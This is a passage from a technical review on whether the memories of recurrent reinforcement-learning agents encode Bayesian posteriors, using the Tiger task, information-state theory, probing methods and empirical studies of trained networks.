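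Neither term in the excess can be negative, so a small excess means both that the memory lost little and that the probe fitted well. A large excess could come from either term. When the memory stores the first hearing and whether the second agreed, a linear probe gives the side heard first a probability of 0.85 whether or not the second agreed, so the excess is again 0.21 bits. But that memory has lost nothing, so all of the excess is fitting error. Recalibrating the probe wouldn't help because, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain, recalibration can correct the probabilities attached to a probe's outputs but can't separate cases to which the probe has given the same output. A more flexible probe could separate those cases.

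A decoder's fitting error can be large. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) trained one decoder to recover a correct answer from a language model's final internal state and another to recover it from the model's scores for the candidate answers. The model computes the scores from the state, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the state does. Yet at an early point in the model's training, on questions the model got wrong, the decoder on the scores had a log loss 1.8 lower than the decoder on the state. The decoders had only 20 training examples per answer and were tested on a different wording, so the gap probably comes from fitting error.

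Researchers often can't compute the exact posterior. Perez-Lebel and colleagues offer a partial substitute, in which researchers divide the cases that received the same score by some feature of the input and compare the outcomes. Among the Tiger cases scored 0.85, the probe's guess is right 97% of the time when the hearings agree and 50% when they disagree. A difference too large to be due to chance shows that the output isn't the full posterior. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since another feature of the history might reveal one.

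### Criteria from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode what a person saw from brain activity. Walker and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty that remains given the sensory input from the uncertainty that remains given the neural response. The second is generally larger, because neurons are noisy. They also stress that uncertainty belongs to an observer's belief about the world and depends on the model the observer assumes, which may be wrong. Experimenters therefore can't observe it directly, as they can the orientation of a line on a screen, and have to estimate it either from the input with an ideal-observer model or from behaviour such as confidence reports.

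*Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* used brain imaging to decode full posteriors over the number of items that people had seen. The decoded numbers correlated only weakly with the true ones (r = 0.176 in one of the two scanners), but the width of the posterior correlated with the decoder's error (r = 0.332). The second correlation is a good check on the decoder, but it isn't evidence that the brain represents uncertainty, because a good decoder would produce it whenever some recordings were noisier than others. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Geurts and colleagues that comes closer to showing that it does, because the uncertainty decoded from visual cortex correlated with how uncertain people said they were.

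Walker and colleagues evaluate claims that neural activity represents uncertainty by four criteria. Sensitivity requires the activity to change with uncertainty. Specificity requires this change even when a confounding variable stays fixed. In the Tiger task, for example, uncertainty tends to fall as hearings accumulate, so a signal that only tracked the number of hearings could be mistaken for a signal of certainty. A test of specificity would compare two agreeing hearings with two conflicting ones. Invariance requires the signal to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as which side the tiger is on. Functionality requires the activity to cause behaviour that depends on uncertainty, which a decoder alone can't establish.

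Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, restate the criteria in terms of information. They redefine specificity along the way, as the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. For a feature x and a response r,

sensitivity = I(x; r) ÷ H(x)

specificity = I(x; r) ÷ H(r)

If x is the ideal posterior after two hearings and r is the agent's memory, the measures give:

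| What the memory keeps | Sensitivity to the posterior | Specificity to the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The last hearing | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Both hearings, in order | 1 | 0.86 |
| How far one side is ahead | 1 | 1 |

Both the ordered record and the lead pass the log-loss test, but the record scores lower on specificity because it also keeps the order of two conflicting hearings, which is irrelevant to where the tiger is. Specificity is therefore useful for distinguishing a summary of the history from a recording of it. Pohl and colleagues note that later stages of processing in the brain can't gain information about a stimulus but tend to become more specific to complex features. These quantities are hard to estimate for large vectors of continuous activations, such as a recurrent agent's memory.

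### Whether probabilities need an explicit format

An agent could take proper account of uncertainty without storing a probability anywhere, which is one objection to looking for a posterior in its memory. The optimal Tiger agent that follows a count does this. Walker and colleagues note that even for brains, it is an open question whether observers use full distributions or summaries. Some theories hold that neural activity at any moment is a single sample from the posterior, so uncertainty appears only as variation over time or across neurons. A decoder designed to read a list of probabilities from one snapshot would miss that uncertainty.

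Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, provide good evidence for this objection. They trained ordinary networks on nine perceptual tasks and gave them only the true value or the correct label as feedback. For the tasks with labels, they measured the average divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output, as a percentage of the information that the input carried about the label. This is the excess log loss, scaled so that a perfect posterior scores 0% and the base rate scores 100%. On this scale, the best probe on the last hearing in the Tiger task would score 35%. The networks came close to the exact posterior, although their feedback contained no probabilities.

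In the other tasks, the networks had to output a number, and training with squared error rewarded only the posterior mean. To test whether the networks had also kept the posterior's width, Orhan and Ma took a network that had learned to combine two noisy signals, froze its hidden layer, and built that layer into a larger network that received a third signal. They trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three signals, and it performed nearly optimally. It would have failed if the frozen layer had discarded the reliability of the first two, because the best combination gives more weight to more reliable signals.

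However, the width had no fixed format. In some tasks it appeared in the sparsity of the hidden activity, and in others in the average level. The format also depended on the readout. When Orhan and Ma used a decoder that divided by total activity, the width appeared in the average level instead of the sparsity.

The objection is right about format, and the log-loss test already allows for this by checking whether the memory preserves the posterior in any code. Failing to find a linear code for the posterior is therefore weak evidence against a belief. But if any code counts, a complete recording of the history also qualifies, which makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Orhan and Ma suspect that decodable uncertainty is a generic property of networks like theirs, because even a few random projections of an input tend to preserve the information in it.

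A stronger claim needs evidence that a reader can use the uncertainty in new situations. The frozen-layer experiment provides some, because the new reader had to use the width for a task that the layer hadn't been trained on. Orhan and Ma also trained networks on only two combinations of signal strength, in which both signals were equally reliable, then tested them on signals that differed in reliability. One network learned from as few as 50 examples and still shifted its weight correctly towards the more reliable signal. They describe this as a limited test because it changed only the reliability of the evidence. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, argue that even for brains, there isn't yet enough behavioural evidence that uncertainty is represented throughout perception rather than only at the point of decision.

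The Tiger task could provide a similar test. Suppose hearings are 65% accurate in some episodes and 85% in others, and the agent is told the accuracy at the start. The lead alone then no longer determines the posterior. A researcher could train a probe on these episodes, freeze it, and run the agent in new episodes where hearings are 75% accurate. The correct posterior after a lead of two would be 0.90. If the frozen probe gave that value, and the correct values for other leads, this would suggest that the agent's memory combines the lead with the accuracy on a common scale.

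## When memory is a sufficient statistic for control

The log-loss test checks whether memory keeps all the information in the history about the hidden state. Acting well may require less, because an agent can forget anything that has no bearing on its future choices. A probe for the full posterior would then register a loss that doesn't affect how well the agent acts.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

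A summary of the history is sufficient for a purpose if the rest of the history wouldn't help with that purpose. A memory h that the agent computes from its history η is

- sufficient for the state if p(s | h) = p(s | η), the condition behind the log-loss test;
- sufficient for observations if p(o | h, a) = p(o | η, a) for every action a, where o is the next observation;
- sufficient for control if an agent that sees only h at each step can earn as much reward, on average, as one that sees the whole history.

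If rewards depend only on the state and the action, a memory that is always sufficient for the state is also sufficient for observations and for control. The converse is false, as two changes to the Tiger task show. Suppose the first hearing also reveals the tiger's sex, which never matters again. A memory that omits this detail has lost information about the state, but it still predicts every later hearing and supports the same choices. If instead a radio in the room plays songs in a fixed order, a memory that doesn't track the playlist predicts the next observation badly, but the agent can still earn as much reward.

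*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes the radio case in general terms. The state has two parts that change independently of each other, the agent sees both, and the reward depends on only one. Remembering that part is enough for control but not for predicting the whole next observation.

A memory can also give the correct probabilities for future observations and still be useless for control. If every hearing after the first were a coin toss, a memory that retained nothing from the first would still correctly assign 50% to each later outcome, but it wouldn't help the agent choose a door. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the general point that a predictive state supports control only if it also preserves the distinctions that affect reward.

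This gap closes if rewards count as observations, since the forgetful memory can't predict the reward for opening a door. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, note that this assumption is implicit in research on learning in POMDPs. Past rewards can also carry information about the hidden state, which is why *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the history.

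### Why the belief is enough

The proof that the belief suffices for control works backwards from the last action. Let R(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. The value of taking action a with belief b, and then acting as well as possible, is

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

Here b′ is the belief that the Bayes filter computes after observation o, and V(b′) is the value of the best action at b′. With one action left, only the first sum remains, and it depends on the history only through b. With two actions left, the second sum also depends on the probabilities of the possible observations, the beliefs they lead to and the values of those beliefs, all of which follow from b. The same reasoning extends the result to any number of actions, and to tasks that never end if rewards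 are discounted, because very distant rewards then add almost nothing to the value.

In the Tiger task, suppose the agent has two actions left, no discounting and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average, and the agent's best last action is then to listen, for a total of −7.5. Listening first has a reward of −1, but the last action is then worth about 4.7 on average, the same as for the agent that remembered both hearings, for a total of about +3.7. These numbers are the same whether the agent reached 0.85 by hearing left once or by hearing left, right, left.

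*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) states that two histories with the same belief lead to the same probabilities of future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions. The POMDP can therefore be treated as a fully observed decision problem whose state is the belief.

### Information states

The backward argument uses only two facts about the belief, which are that it predicts the reward and that it predicts its own next value. Subramanian and colleagues turn these into a definition. A memory h is an information state if, for every history and every action,

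E[r | η, a] = E[r | h, a]

p(h′ | η, a) = p(h′ | h, a)

where r is the next reward and h′ the next memory state. Putting h in place of b in the argument then shows that the best policy based on h is as good as the best policy based on the whole history. The hidden state doesn't appear in either condition. Some earlier definitions also required the memory to predict the hidden state, but the proof doesn't need this.

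Self-prediction alone is too weak, because a memory that never changes predicts itself perfectly, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations*. Subramanian and colleagues also give a stronger substitute for the second condition that is often easier to check. The memory must update from its old value, the action and the new observation, and it must predict that observation as well as the history does. A recurrent network updates this way by construction, so only the predictions need testing. Conditional probing could show whether adding the history to the memory improves predictions of rewards and observations. If it does, the memory fails this stronger test, but it might still be an information state if the history improves only predictions of something like the radio.

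Ni and colleagues rank these properties by strength. A recurrent memory that predicts rewards and observations is an information state, and an information state determines the optimal value of every action, but neither converse holds. Ordinary recurrent agents learn from reward alone, and their training targets only those values. Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect a full posterior in their memory, even after perfect training.

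In some tasks, the action values determine the posterior. In the Tiger task, the value of opening the right-hand door is 110p − 100 plus a constant for what follows, where p is the posterior probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, so anyone who can read that value from memory can solve for p. But to choose well, an agent only needs to know which action has the highest value.

### Records, counts and best actions

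A complete recording of the history is always an information state. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that this is true for any random process, and that using the complete past as the state gives no compression. Such a recording also passes the log-loss test, so decoding the full posterior from a memory doesn't show that the memory is compact.

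The net count of hearings in the Tiger task is compact. The count and the belief determine each other, so the count is the belief expressed in a different form, and it is an information state for the same reason the belief is.

Subramanian and colleagues describe a maintenance problem with a similar shortcut. A machine wears out at random, and its operator learns its condition only by inspecting it. The condition at the last inspection (after any repair) and the time since then form an information state. Someone who knew how fast the machine wears could compute the posterior from this pair, but the operator can update the pair without knowing that.

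Control can require even less than an information state. Under the optimal Tiger policy, the count never goes beyond two, because the agent then opens a door and starts again. A counter with five values, from two ahead on the left to two ahead on the right, therefore loses no reward. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) measures the unavoidable loss from limiting a controller to B bits of memory, or 2ᴮ memory states. By this measure, three bits are enough to eliminate the loss in the Tiger task.

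The five-value counter is still not an information state, because the definition covers every history, including those the agent would never choose to produce. If an experimenter forced the agent to listen again after a lead of two, the lead might grow to three, which the counter cannot record. Opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 after a lead of two on the left and 9.4 after a lead of three. Testing a probe on these forced histories would reveal errors that never affect the agent's normal performance.

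Storing only the current best action discards too much information. The best action is to listen both at the start and after a single hearing on the left, so the memory is the same in both cases. If the next hearing is on the left, the agent should listen again in the first case and open the right-hand door in the second. The stored action is correct each time, but the agent can't work out from it what to store next. In terms of the definition, the chance that one more hearing makes opening the right-hand door the best action is zero at the start and 74.5% after one hearing on the left.

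Keeping only the last two hearings also fails, though less obviously. The agent remembers the same thing after "left, left" as after "right, left, left", but in the second case left leads by only one and the agent should keep listening. A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because a long alternation of left and right can fill it.

Sinha and Mahajan also use a window of recent observations as their simple example of a memory that need not be an information state. They show that an agent with such a memory may do best by acting randomly. In one of their tasks, the agent receives no information and must follow the same rule at every step. Its best policy chooses randomly between two actions, taking one with a probability of about 0.39, and does better than always taking either one. An agent with an information state never needs to act randomly.

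### When a point estimate is enough

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the state changes linearly, the noise is normally distributed, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the action. The posterior is a normal distribution, which the Kalman filter tracks through its mean and covariance. Suppose an agent tries to stay near zero on a line. Each action a shifts its position by a, plus noise with variance 1, and a sensor reports the new position with noise of variance 2. If the posterior has mean m and variance v, the filter computes

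v′ = 2(v + 1) ÷ (v + 3)

m′ = m + a + (v′ ÷ 2)(o − m − a)

The formula for the variance contains neither the observation nor the action, so the observations affect only the mean. From a starting value of 4, the variance always falls to 1.43, then 1.10, then 1.02, and converges to 1.

The variance doesn't affect the choice of action either. Suppose the cost is the squared position plus some multiple of the squared action. The expected squared position is m² + v, and since no action can change v, the agent can ignore it. The best action is the same as if the agent knew it was at m. The agent therefore needs only a point estimate to choose its action, even though it is never certain of its position.

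Subramanian and colleagues accordingly list the mean alone as an information state for this problem, whereas *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* gives the mean and the covariance. The difference is small because the covariance, though part of the posterior, follows a fixed schedule. A memory that holds the mean therefore needs to track at most the time step as well, and only until the covariance settles.

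A probe that recovered only the mean from such an agent would have found everything that control requires, so failing to decode a full posterior doesn't show that a memory is inadequate. This conclusion depends on the variance following a fixed schedule. If the sensor became noisier in fog, or if the agent could move to a place with a better view, the variance would depend on the history and the memory would have to keep track of it. Uncertainty also depends on the history in the Tiger task, where two hearings leave much more of it when they conflict than when they agree.

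### Approximate information states

A trained network will rarely meet the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow an error in each. Alongside the memory, an approximate information state has a model r̂ of the reward and a model p̂ of the next memory state, such that for every history and action

|E[r | η, a] − r̂(h, a)| ≤ ε

d(p(h′ | η, a), p̂(h′ | h, a)) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance between probability distributions. An agent that plans with these models and acts on the result loses at most

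2(ε + γρδ) ÷ (1 − γ)

in value compared with the best policy based on the full history. The factor ρ converts the distance d into units of reward. If d is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values that the approximate model assigns to any memory state. Each step can add an error of up to ε + γρδ to the estimated value of an action, and discounting makes these errors sum to that amount divided by 1 − γ. The 2 covers the case in which the agent overrates the action it takes and underrates the one it should have taken. With γ = 0.95, perfect self-prediction and a reward error of 0.1, the loss is at most 4.

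The bound guarantees that small prediction errors cause little loss, but large errors can also be harmless, so the bound can be loose. After a hundred hearings on the right and then four on the left, the five-value Tiger counter is two ahead on the left, although the tiger is almost certainly on the right. The counter has the same value after a hundred hearings on the left. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is close to −100 after the first history and +10 after the second, so any single prediction must be wrong by about 55 or more for one of them. With γ = 0.95, the bound on the loss is then about 2,200, the entire gap between finding the tiger at every step and finding the reward at every step. The counter's actual loss is zero, because an agent that follows the optimal policy never produces either history.

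The same framework gives a guarantee for decoded beliefs. Suppose a decoder recovers the posterior from memory with a total absolute error of at most ε for every history, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues show that the agent can then choose actions from the decoded belief and lose at most

2ε ÷ (1 − γ) + 6γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 23, out of a largest possible loss of 40. Probing studies also provide weaker evidence than the guarantee requires, because they report the average error over the histories the agent visited. That average can be low even if the errors are large in rare situations, some of which may be the ones where a decision matters most.

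Agents can also be trained to reduce the two errors. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding them to the loss of recurrent agents significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated mazes of a gridworld benchmark.

### Predictions as states, and minimality

Predictive state representations dispense with hidden states altogether. They summarise the history by the probabilities of future observations under chosen sequences of actions, such as the chance of hearing the tiger on the left if the agent listens now. Researchers can build them from observable data alone. In the Tiger task, one such probability is enough. If q is the chance that the next hearing is on the left, then

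q = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p

A memory that stored q = 0.745 would thus hold the belief p = 0.85 without referring to a tiger. Subramanian and colleagues caution that these representations predict future observations but not necessarily rewards, so they can have the same gap as the memory that no longer contained the one useful hearing.

A sufficient summary is minimal if dropping any distinction it keeps would make it insufficient. The belief often isn't minimal for control. Subramanian and colleagues describe tasks that are symmetrical around zero, where an agent should make the same decisions at +3 as at −3, apart from a reflection that doesn't affect the reward. The distance from zero is then an information state, and the agent can forget which side it is on. In computational mechanics, causal states are a minimal summary for predicting a process that no agent controls.

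Memory may also be small because the current observation supplies some of the information the agent needs. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) calls a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks an agent's progress through a task, "perfect" if its state and the current observation together predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. If an agent's policy receives both its memory and the current observation, a probe on the memory alone would underestimate the information available to the agent.

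### Linear memories and the log belief

Some recurrent networks update their memory linearly. They multiply the old memory by a matrix and add an encoding of the new input. It isn't obvious that they could track a posterior, because the Bayes filter multiplies probabilities and rescales them. Taking logarithms removes part of the difficulty. Let w(s) be the logarithm of the probability of state s before rescaling. The filter becomes

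w′(s′) = ln[Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) exp w(s)] + ln O(o | s′, a)

The correction step is now an addition, but the prediction step still takes the logarithm of a sum. If the action moves every state to a different state with certainty, each sum has only one nonzero term. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, and the prediction step moves each entry of w to its new position, which a matrix can do.

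Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a linear memory with one unit per state can therefore reproduce these log probabilities exactly. Exponentiating and rescaling them gives the exact belief. The simplest case is listening in the Tiger task, where the tiger stays in place and the difference between the two log probabilities is 1.73 times the difference between the number of times it is heard on each side.

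The theorem assumes a finite number of states and deterministic transitions. When the agent's actions affect the transitions, no two states can lead to the same next state under the same action, and the matrix has to change with the action. Without actions, states can merge in this way, but the encoder may then need several recent observations and the time step. Zhao and colleagues construct the memory from the true transition and observation probabilities. Their construction shows that a linear network can hold the posterior, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a network. They leave open how well standard encoders can approximate their constructed encoder.

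Their other main theorem allows transitions that are nearly deterministic, with departures whose probability is proportional to a small number ε. The memory update becomes

w′ = (1 − δ)Pw + δ ln O(o | ·)

where the matrix P moves the entries as the deterministic part of the transition would, and δ sets how quickly new evidence replaces old. As ε approaches zero, the long-run probability that the top-ranked state is wrong also approaches zero, provided that δ shrinks too, but more slowly than ε. With a suitable δ, the error falls at the rate ε ln(1/ε), the same as for the exact filter.

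This result requires every observation to be possible in every recurring state. The version with actions also requires that no two states have the same observation probabilities, which rules out perceptual aliasing, where different places produce the same observation. The version without actions allows two states to share the same probabilities if the observations that follow them differ.

The theorem also covers only the best guess. Suppose the tiger occasionally changes doors and the memory starts at zero. The difference between the two entries is then a weighted average of zero and the evidence from single hearings, so it can never exceed 1.73, which converts directly to a probability of 0.85, however many times in a row the agent hears the tiger on the left. The exact posterior can approach 0.977 when the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1. A probe could scale the entries up, but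 the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting probabilities would be calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues tested these memories in a game called RingWorld. The agent moves one or two steps in either direction around a ring of 12 positions, with a 5% chance each of overshooting and slipping. At each step it observes only which of four beacons is strongest, and it has to stay at two goal positions and avoid three traps. Agents that received the exact belief earned the most. The exact logits were also sufficient for optimal control, since the belief is a simple function of them, but agents that received them learned slowly and inconsistently because the logits became increasingly negative. The approximate linear filter keeps its values bounded, and agents that used its raw output quickly learned to earn high rewards.

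## Recurrent agents measured against exact posteriors

In RingWorld, Zhao and colleagues computed the posterior and gave it to some of their agents. Other researchers train a network on rewards alone, compute the posterior separately, and check how much of it the network's memory contains. This method works only in simple tasks with known probabilities, but it shows how uncertain the agent should have been at every step, which Guo and colleagues had no way of knowing.

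### Q-learning in a T-shaped maze

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent Q-learners, networks that estimate the value of each action (its Q-value) from the history. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained five types of recurrent network, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, four times each on every task. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the memory state h and the belief b.

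Mutual information between vectors is hard to calculate directly, so they trained a separate network, T, that takes a memory state and a belief and returns a number. Some of the pairs it receives come from the same moment of an episode, and others combine a memory state with the belief from a different moment. Whatever T is,

I(h; b) ≥ E_same[T(h, b)] − log E_mixed[exp T(h, b)]

Training T to maximize the right-hand side gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If the memory contained no information about the belief, the two kinds of pair would have the same distribution and the bound could not exceed zero.

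In the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation shows whether the treasure will be up or down at the other end. All the cells between the start and the junction look the same. The agent scores 4 for finding the treasure, and a wrong turn ends the episode. A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions in each of two layouts, or 102 states. An agent with the best policy visits them equally often, so its memory can hold at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, of information about the belief. The best agents' memory held an estimated 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, it held about 7.0 bits out of a possible 7.66.

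Agents whose memories contained more information about the belief also tended to earn more. The correlations below pool all five types of network at every stage of training:

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, unreliable moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

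Some correlation between return and information about the belief is expected, because both rise during training. Differences between network types are better evidence of a link. In the shorter maze, for example, the LSTM struggled to reach a high return, and its hidden state contained much less information about the belief than those of the other networks at the same stage of training.

### What the 6.5 bits consist of

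In the basic T-Maze, moves never fail, so the history always determines exactly where the agent is, and the belief gives one state a probability of 1. The 6.67 bits measure how much the belief varies from one moment to another, while the entropy within each belief is always zero. Lambrechts and colleagues use this fact to check that their estimates are close to the known maximum. But it also means that the near-perfect score is evidence only that the memory tracks the state, not that the agent represents uncertainty.

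The tracking itself is simple because, under the best policy, the agent's position equals the number of steps it has taken. A memory that counted steps would have 5.67 bits of information about the belief, and remembering the first observation would supply the remaining bit.

| What the memory keeps | Information about the belief (bits) | Treasures found |
|---|---|---|
| The layout and the current observation | 1.28 | All |
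| The number of steps taken | 5.67 | Half |
| The layout and the number of steps taken | 6.67 | All |
| The complete history | 6.67 | All |

An agent that remembers the layout can walk right until it sees the junction and then turn the correct way, so 1.28 bits are enough for the highest possible return. Yet no trained network with less than 5 bits achieved that return, probably because Q-learning trains the network to estimate values as well as to choose actions. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lambrechts and colleagues used, the treasure is worth 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. A network needs some record of how far it has come to get these values right.

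The last row of the table shows another limitation of mutual information. A perfect recording of the history has the maximum possible information about the belief in any task, and mutual information does not measure how accessible that information is.

A memory can also carry information about the belief without carrying any about the hidden state. After two hearings in the Tiger task, the belief has three possible values and an entropy of 1.56 bits. A memory that recorded only whether the hearings agreed would have 0.82 bits of information about the belief, slightly more than the 0.75 bits in a memory of only the last hearing. But agreement alone doesn't help to locate the tiger, so ranking the two memories by mutual information with the belief would put the less useful one first for an agent that has to choose a door.

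### Tasks with real uncertainty

Lambrechts and colleagues also ran a version of the T-Maze in which 30% of moves go in a random direction. After ten attempts to move right, the agent is probably about seven cells along, give or take two, and it can't tell its position from what it observes in the corridor. The best agents had at least 4.5 bits of information about the belief. In this version the posterior does have a spread, but the spread doesn't affect the best action, which is still to go right until the junction.

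Uncertainty matters more in Mountain Hike, where the agent crosses a two-dimensional landscape towards a summit. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude, and its moves are also noisy. In the harder version, it starts facing one of four directions and must infer which from the altitude readings. Position is continuous, so the researchers approximated the posterior with a particle filter. Returns rose sharply as the estimated information about the posterior in the agent's memory went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. This is better evidence than the near-maximal score in the basic maze, because an agent that ignored its orientation would often walk the wrong way. However, the maximum possible information is unknown in this task, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the posterior is missing from memory.

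Their most informative experiment added one or four variables that drift at random and never affect the reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each. As a GRU network trained, its hidden state came to carry more information about the belief over the relevant variables and less about the belief over the irrelevant ones. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Most of the other networks behaved similarly, but the BRC kept its information about the irrelevant variable even when there was only one, and with four it also failed to earn a high return.

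A network that only recorded its history would keep the irrelevant readings, so the fall is evidence against that explanation. The network probably began with more of this information because of the reservoir effect, and training then removed it. But the full posterior also covers the irrelevant variables, so in that respect training moved the memory away from the posterior over the whole state and towards a summary sufficient for control.

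The main results cover only histories the agents' own policies produced. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore tested GRU agents on histories with increasing shares of random actions. Information about the belief still rose over training, even when every action was random, although there was less of it when more actions were random. They suggest that exploration during training exposed the networks to varied histories, and that estimating Q-values requires a richer summary than acting well does. The test also weakens the step-counting explanation, because random actions break the link between time and position.

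### Networks trained to predict reward

Hennig and colleagues removed actions altogether and trained networks to predict future reward in tasks that neuroscientists had used with mice. In these tasks, an odour is followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later by a liquid reward. The reward always arrives in one version, but in the other, 10% of trials have no reward and nothing marks the omission. The network then has to infer from the elapsed time whether a reward is still coming.

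In the version with omissions, the exact posterior probability that a reward is on its way is 0.90 immediately after the odour. If two seconds pass without a reward, it falls to about 0.79, because most rewards would have arrived by then. After 2.8 seconds it is zero. The researchers divided time into 0.2-second steps and defined 25 hidden states, which combine the phase of the trial with the time spent in it.

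They trained twelve GRU networks with 50 units on each version. The networks received only the odours and rewards, and were trained to predict a single number, the discounted future reward. They then fitted a linear probe to reconstruct all 25 entries of the belief from the hidden state. In the version without omissions, the probe explained 61% of the variance (R²) in the belief for trained networks and 38% for the same networks before training. With omissions, the figures were 67% and 41%. A classifier trained to predict the true state from the hidden state also came close to the log-likelihood of the exact posterior.

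Training clearly raised the score, but the untrained networks already reached about 60% of it. The criticism of the basic T-Maze also applies to the version without omissions, where the odour, the reward and the time elapsed always determine the state. Only the version with omissions tests whether the memory contains graded probabilities. A full record of the history is a less likely explanation here than it was for mutual information, because the probe was linear. Before fitting the probe, the researchers also added noise to every unit equal to 5% of its normal variation, which would hide information stored in tiny differences in activity.

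The networks also produced nearly the same prediction errors as a model that computes exact beliefs and learns a value for each state. These errors matched a pattern in the dopamine activity of mice, which researchers had taken as indirect evidence that animals compute beliefs. Since networks that weren't trained to compute beliefs also produced the pattern, it is weaker evidence than it seemed.

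### Value without a belief-like memory

Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately in the task with omissions, but the linear probe recovered much less of the belief from them. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a belief-like memory isn't necessary for estimating value. In tasks without actions, the value of a history is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief,

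V = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

where V(s) is the value of being in state s. The network only has to get this one sum right, and many different beliefs could give the same sum.

Their conclusion holds for linear codes. A linear probe on two units can only produce outputs that lie on a plane, so it could not have reproduced a 25-entry belief however much information the units held. The belief in this task depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward and how long ago it happened, and two units could in principle store both. The classifier for the true state was also linear, so neither test shows whether the small networks had lost the information or stored it in a nonlinear code.

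Larger networks with random weights showed the opposite pattern. Hennig and colleagues fixed the recurrent weights and trained only a linear readout of value. When the weights were suitably scaled, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear probe could decode the belief from them. The reservoir effect can therefore make a full posterior decodable, as well as a best guess.

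How the memory changed over time did separate trained from untrained networks. Hennig and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as there is no input. In the task with omissions, the belief has only one, which corresponds to waiting for the next odour. An odour moves the belief away from this point, and if no reward follows, the belief returns after 15 steps. After a reward, it returns in about 10 steps, because the next odour can't come sooner.

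Most trained networks also had a single fixed point. The two exceptions were trained on the task without omissions, where a second fixed point is allowed because the belief is undefined if an expected reward never arrives. Every trained network, from 2 to 100 units, took longer to return to its fixed point after an odour than after a reward, as the belief does. The best random networks with a trained readout took around 200 steps after either event. Networks trained without omissions took longer to return after an odour than any network trained with omissions, which makes sense because a reward had always followed the odour in their training.

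This is good evidence that training gave the networks a memory suited to the task, but it isn't enough to show that the memory holds a posterior. Expected reward changes over the same periods, from an odour until the last moment a reward could arrive, and from a reward until the next odour becomes possible. A network that kept only what it needed to predict reward could therefore pass the test without storing the rest of the belief, and the two-unit networks may have done this.

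In another task, rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the current block from the rewards. After training, its activity settled into one state after small rewards and another after large ones. The exact filter keeps the two beliefs apart for as long as nothing happens, but the network's two states eventually merged, though only after gaps longer than any in training.

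### Inferring which task it is

The hidden variable can also be the task. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks and keeps its memory across several episodes of each, so it can work out which task it faces. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that this memory acts as a belief about the task.

One study compared an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory was erased between episodes. After the first episode, the second agent was told which task it was in. The reasoning was that if the two agents behaved alike, the ordinary agent must have been carrying a belief about the task from one episode to the next. In one test, one of two levers always gave a reward and the other never did. Both agents tried a lever at random and then chose the rewarding one for the other nine pulls, for an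 average total reward of 9.5. They also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end.

Alver and Precup never decoded a belief or compared one with a posterior. In both tests, the first episode removes all uncertainty, since a lever that doesn't pay must be the wrong one. The agent could therefore follow the rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" without storing a probability. It could match an agent that already knew the better lever only because no uncertainty remained. If the better lever paid 85% of the time and the other 15%, one pull would be about as informative as one hearing in the Tiger task, and an agent that knew the better lever would outperform even an ideal observer that had to infer it.

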